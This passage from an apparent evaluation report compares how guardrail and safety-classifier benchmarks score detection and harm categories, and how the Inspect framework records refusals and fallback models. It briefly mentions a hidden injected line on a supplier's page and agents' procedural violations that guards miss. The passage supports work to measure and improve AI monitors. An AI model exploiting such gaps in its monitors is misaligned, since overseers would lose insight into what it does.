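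Artificial Analysis's headline score is the average F1 on three datasets. Ferrer objects that F1 favours systems that flag more inputs, even when the total cost of their errors is the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are harmful, and a guard misses 10 of them and raises 90 false alarms. It makes 100 errors, as does a guard that flags nothing, but its F1 is 0.64 and the other guard's is 0. If misses are worse than false alarms, it is clearer to assign misses a higher cost than to use F1. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by also reporting the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed.

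Results reported by category can also be misleading, because they may not measure whether a guard chose the right category. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and reports accuracy for each category. But it counts an answer as correct if the guard refuses a harmful prompt or allows a benign one, so these figures measure detection within each category.

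| Benchmark | Main scores | Do they show wrong categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | F1, share of unsafe caught, share of safe allowed, speed | No |
| Kang and colleagues | F1, recall and false-alarm rate | No, although the data cover more than 400 risk categories |
| Mo and colleagues | Accuracy, F1 for "unsafe", macro and micro category F1 | Only mixed with missed detections |
| *HINTBench* | Scores with and without the type of mistake, confusion matrices | Yes, for agents' own mistakes |
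| Choi and colleagues | Accuracy on risk, type of risk and hazard | Yes, among the risks that the guard detected |

Mo and colleagues score the categories, and their data would allow a cost-based comparison if someone supplied the costs. *HINTBench* has the most useful format. Each row of its confusion matrices shows the percentage of a true category that received each label, with a separate column for misses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed more than 48% of procedural violations and mistook about a third as many for departures from the agent's goal, so detection is the larger problem for that category.

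*TRACE* (2026) scores whether a guard points to the right evidence for its verdict, in addition to measuring the rates of false alarms and misses. If a guard labeled the supplier's page a jailbreak but quoted the hidden line as evidence, the router could still trace that line to the page.

The 1999 contest set a separate penalty for each type of confusion between categories, but none of these benchmarks does. A shared penalty table would suit few companies, since they respond to harmful inputs differently, but a benchmark that published full confusion matrices would let each company apply its own penalties.

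### What Inspect records

Evaluation software can also fail to record the harm category. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, records the category when a Claude model's response ends in a refusal, according to the *Fallbacks* page of its documentation. If a fallback model answers instead, Anthropic's API doesn't report why the first model declined, so Inspect can't record the category.

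This makes it hard to study the cases where the category may have affected which model answered. Inspect records which model the tester requested, which one answered, how many requests fell back, and how many turns sticky routing sent straight to the fallback. A tester could therefore see that Opus 4.8 answered a request meant for Fable 5, but not whether the classifier had labeled the request as cyber.

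The missing category can also make Inspect's cost estimate too low, because Inspect can't determine whether Anthropic charged for a refusal that came before any output.

When a refusal has no fallback, Inspect by default passes it on for scoring like any other answer, and it typically gets zero, the same as a failed attempt. A low score could then mean that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier stopped it. Testers can turn on the fail_on_refusal setting, which reports the refusal and its category as an error. They also need to tell Inspect to continue after errors, or the evaluation will normally stop at the first refusal.

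A tester could get both the category and the final outcome by running each input twice, once without fallbacks and once with them. This should work well for single requests. In a long task, the agent may act differently in each run, so the category from one run may not explain the fallback in the other.
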